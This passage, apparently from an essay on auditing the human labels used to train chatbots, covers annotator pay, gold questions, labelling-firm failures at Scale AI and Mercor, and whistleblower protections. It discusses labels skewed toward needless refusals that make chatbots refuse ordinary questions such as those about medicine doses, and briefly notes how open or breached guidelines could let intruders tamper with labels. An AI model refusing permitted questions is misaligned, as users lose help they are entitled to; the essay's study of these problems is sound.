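|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores | Yes, with several labels per item | Helps | No | No |
| Gold questions | Yes | Yes, to score individuals | Yes, to write the answers | No |
| Labelling by a second firm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Re-labelling by topic | Yes | Helps | Yes | No |
| Comparing batches | Yes, with dates | Helps | Helps | No |
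| WIMHF, by Movva and colleagues | Yes | Helps | Helps | No |
| Annotator policy models, by Oesterling and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, or expert labels | No |
| Automatic cleaning, by Shi and colleagues | Yes | No | Helps | Yes, a reward model trained on the labels |
| Recorded steps, by Lyu and Rahmani | Yes, with the stored answers and rules | No | Yes, to judge the rules | No |
| Training a small model on the labels | Yes | No | Helps | No, the auditor trains one |

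## Who has the information and the incentive to audit

An auditor who finds that annotators wrongly refused most questions about medicines still has to find out why, and the person who knows may be hard to reach. An annotator might remember a supervisor telling her to refuse any question that mentioned a dose, but, like Katya at Mercor, she probably doesn't know which company will train on her labels. The essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a student who labelled maths problems for Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, on projects with code names such as Cabbage Patch.

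The labelling firm has the guidelines and the logs, but it doesn't know what other data the developer will mix with its labels. Plaintiffs suing Mercor, a labelling firm, allege that it monitors its contractors' computers and shares the data with clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims, but if this one is true, some developers could already check how long annotators spend on each pair.

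The developer knows its policy, the mix of datasets and how the model turned out, but often doesn't know who the subcontractors are. Outsiders can question the chatbot and read what the companies publish. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, observes that data suppliers have a significant indirect influence on the final product, while the product's users often see little of what happened earlier in the chain.

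### Paying for effort that nobody can observe

A developer can count the labels it receives but can't see whether an annotator read both responses. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work whose quality depends on effort the principal can't observe. If the developer pays a fixed amount per label, the annotator earns most by reading as little as possible, so the developer links part of her pay to a check of her work.

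Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse one such contract mathematically. The company pays a base wage and adds a bonus if the annotator passes a test on n gold questions hidden in her work. She knows the rule and chooses the level of effort that suits her best, given the expected pay and the trouble of reading carefully. The researchers compare the result with an ideal contract, in which the company could observe her effort directly. They prove that under the best bonus scheme, the gap between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to

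1 / √(n log n)

This is slow because she adjusts her effort to the test. If her effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether she would pass would fall exponentially as the company added questions.

Suppose she is always right when she reads carefully and guesses otherwise, and she needs 80 percent on the gold questions to earn the bonus. With 10 gold questions, she has a 93 percent chance of the bonus if she reads 80 percent of the pairs carefully. With 100 questions, the same care would make the bonus almost certain, and she could read only 70 percent of the pairs carefully and still have a 93 percent chance. The longer test measures her effort more accurately, so she has less reason to aim above the pass mark. The company can raise the pass mark, but then it has to adjust the pay too.

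*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, finds that pay which rises steadily with the score works better than an all-or-nothing bonus. Under such pay, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the researchers prove that no other contract can make it shrink faster. If these rates held exactly, going from 25 gold questions to 100 would reduce the gap to 25 percent of its size, compared with about 42 percent under the bonus.

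The same paper examines having an expert check each annotator's labels. On three of the four preference datasets tested, the expert would need to read about 100 to 500 labels to distinguish a fully diligent annotator from a somewhat careless one, because many of the choices were close. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would cover a few hundred of them. As the researchers point out, the company could hire the experts to do the labelling for the same money, but it would then need someone to check the experts. As a cheaper check, they propose giving each annotator some pairs twice to see whether the answers match.

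### Effort is not the same as accuracy

These proofs have little bearing on systematic skew because both papers assume that a careless annotator guesses at random, so her mistakes go in both directions. An annotator who always picks the refusal because it is shorter isn't guessing, and she would give the same answer if shown the same comparison again. Gold questions could catch her if the substantive answer is the right choice in enough of them. But an annotator who carefully follows a skewed guideline counts as making a full effort in the model, and she gets the bonus if the gold answers follow the same guideline.

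The choice of gold questions could make this worse. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with people on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But a reward model that had learned to favour refusals might prefer some needless refusals with high certainty, and the test would then penalise annotators who judged those pairs correctly. The researchers suggest that experts make the final selection, which helps if the experts know the developer's policy.

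In their experiment with 90 annotators, those who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who missed at least one. The difference was larger than with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. So well-disguised questions seem better at identifying accurate annotators, but the comparison doesn't show that a bonus makes anyone more careful.

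Both models also leave out the labelling firm, which usually stands between the developer and the annotator. The developer sets a test for the firm, and the firm sets another for its annotators. If neither test counts needless refusals in each subject, neither the firm nor its annotators earn anything by avoiding them.

### When annotators cannot choose to work carefully

Some annotators say they have little control over how carefully they work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers also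 complained of unclear evaluation metrics. This undermines the theory behind a bonus, which assumes that annotators know what the test rewards.

The survey is small, and both organisations campaign for better conditions. It records workers' opinions about accuracy, without any check of the labels. Still, time pressure could lead annotators to favour refusals, which are quicker to read.

Sometimes the developer creates the pressure to rush. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor using the pseudonym Victoria recalls that the client, a leading AI lab, sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. This is a single anonymous account, but if a developer did this, it could not fairly blame the labelling firm for careless labels.

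Pay can also discourage checking. The student in circe's essay took a job advertised at $50 an hour, but about half of his tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. His work was in mathematics, not safety, but if a platform pays half as much for checking work as for producing it, its best people have a good reason to avoid checking.

### How bad labels could drive out good ones

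If buyers can't recognise quality, careful sellers may leave the market. Akerlof made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Owners know whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

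In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A unit of quality is worth 1 to an owner and 1.5 to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars with a quality below p, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. The average car for sale is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. This is less than the price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

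A labelling firm could face the same problem. It might spend a fifth more than its rivals on checking refusals by subject. If the developer's tests can't detect the difference, the developer will choose a cheaper firm, and the careful firm must drop the checks or lose the contract.

Akerlof's argument depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. That is plausible for careless work, which shows up in the labelling firm's logs, but a firm that wrote an ambiguous guideline may not know that the guideline skewed the labels. Akerlof also considers a market in which buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality, and in that market trade continues at a price that reflects the expected quality. Labels could therefore keep selling with a skew that neither side has looked for. The firm also has a reason not to look, because once it finds a skew, it has to pay for repairs or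 keep quiet about a known fault.

The market for labels also differs from the used-car market in ways that should help developers, who buy repeatedly, can relabel a sample and can leave a bad supplier. Akerlof expected people who could identify and guarantee quality to profit from doing so. He thought private institutions might develop to solve the problem, but warned that they could concentrate power.

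### Spam at Scale AI

The best-documented case of bad work at a labelling firm concerns Scale AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a report by Inc magazine, which obtained internal documents about a programme that trained Google's AI systems. The programme was meant to use experts, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, in the form of gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning.

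Former contractors also told Inc that many spammers still got paid, that nobody verified degrees, and that people Scale had removed came back by disguising their location. One former manager said another team had once sent his team 800 spammers. Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents are good evidence that Scale had a spam problem, but they don't establish that Google trained on any of it.

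Gibberish also adds mostly random error. Text copied from a chatbot is more worrying, because hundreds of contributors who used the same chatbot would submit work with the same biases.

Scale's response may have changed the labels too. According to Inc, Scale instructed staff in memos and guidelines to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Akerlof describes employers who can't tell good applicants from bad and use race as a rough guide to ability, which excludes capable people. Scale could have excluded a careful annotator in Nairobi in the same way. If a firm did this on a safety project, the remaining annotators might also differ from the original group in what they consider harmful.

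Buyers don't seem to have punished Scale for the spam. Google stopped working with the firm only after Meta bought its stake in June 2025, more than a year after the period the documents cover. OpenAI cut ties within days of the deal, as Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, so leaving was fairly easy. The timing suggests that both companies cared more about a competitor's stake in their supplier than about spam. But if Scale's account is correct, Google received no spam and had no reason to punish Scale.

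Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* cites several unnamed sources who said that researchers in TBD Labs, a Meta AI unit, considered Scale's data low in quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. These opinions are reported secondhand, without measurements to support them. If the account is accurate, even a 49 percent stake in Scale did not guarantee Meta good labels.

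Scale's guidelines were also poorly protected. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 documents from Scale's projects that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. Some of the files were editable, so a stranger could have added a sentence about refusals to a manual and skewed the work of everyone who followed it, though TechRepublic doesn't report that this happened.

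### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, Mercor disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. Social Media Today, citing Wired, reports that they got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Meta paused all its contracts with Mercor, a spokesperson confirmed.

Kannegieter reports that a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data in the breach, including source code and video interviews with experts, and that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million. It is unclear how much labelled data, if any, the hackers obtained. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions, mostly over their personal information.

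The breach was a security failure, and none of these accounts reports that anyone altered a label. But Mercor supplies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so one intruder could have tampered with labels for several developers at once. Each developer might have caught any tampering by relabelling a sample, but only if it did so after the breach and the sample covered the affected subjects.

A shared supplier could pass on an honest mistake in the same way. If Mercor taught all its annotators to treat questions about doses as dangerous, three of the best-known chatbots might refuse those questions. A user who switched between them would still get no help, and a developer that compared its model with its rivals' would see nothing unusual.

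Mercor lost Meta's work because of the breach, but by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The investors may have concluded that someone else's software was at fault, or that developers had few good alternatives. If developers do have few alternatives, their threat to leave over a skewed batch of data is not very convincing.

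### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can't easily discover which firm labelled which data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* tried to reconstruct the industry's relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs, and found about 9,700 organisations. The paper acknowledges that public documents omit private deals. Such a map can show that a labelling firm works for a developer if either has announced it, but not whether the work involved safety or what the contract's terms on errors were.

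Developers also disclose little themselves. The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they publish, found that training data was among the subjects they were most secretive about. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic says that workers from outside platforms helped with preference selection and safety evaluation, and that it expects those platforms to pay and treat workers fairly. The card doesn't name the platforms or give an error rate for their labels.

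No developer seems to have published an audit of the safety labels it buys. Chehbouni and colleagues examined Anthropic's harmlessness data, but they were outsiders using a dataset the company had released. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Kannegieter. Redoing 2 percent of their work at the same rates would cost about $30,000 a day, split among all of Mercor's clients.

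In theory, competition should lead developers to publish audits, but only if customers can compare the results. The developer with the best labels would publish first, customers would suspect the others of hiding something, and the next best would then publish too. Without a shared standard, a developer that reported 4 percent needless refusals might look worse than a rival that reported nothing, and its report could help anyone who wanted to sue it.

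Privacy is a better reason to keep labels closed. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that third-party companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. This is only an allegation, but an outside auditor who read real conversations would raise the same concern. Developers could avoid much of the problem by removing personal details before an audit, or by giving auditors only the pairs whose prompts came from paid writers.

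### Whether annotators can report bad labels

Annotators may be the first to notice a bad instruction, but they have little protection if they report it outside the company. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say data workers must worry about violating restrictive non-disclosure agreements when they organise or speak up. Victoria asked bianet to withhold her name because of the confidentiality clauses in her contract.

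Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, and a skewed safety label usually isn't one. An annotator who told a journalist that her firm's guidelines favoured refusals would be describing poor work rather than a crime. American trade secrets law lets contractors disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation, and it doesn't stop the firm from ending their contracts.

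California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes annotators at an outside firm. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more of the supply chain, including self-employed people and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends the directive to violations of the Act. From late 2027, an annotator in Dublin who reported that a developer had ignored biased labels in a high-risk system could probably rely on the directive, but one in Nairobi could hardly rely on it at all. Even the Dublin annotator would have a much weaker case if the labels were used for an ordinary chatbot, because no clear duty covers them.

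Retaliation is also hard to prove in this kind of work. A platform can stop offering an annotator tasks without dismissing her. Mercor's contracts often end without warning, as Futurism reports, so someone who lost her project after a complaint could rarely show that the complaint was the reason.

A developer could solve part of this problem with a contract that requires the labelling firm to let annotators send anonymous questions and complaints directly to the developer, marked with a project number. The annotator and the developer wouldn't need to know each other's names. Someone at the developer would also have to answer. When the annotator on the Sama project asked OpenAI's researchers about an ambiguous story, the document that records her question shows no reply.
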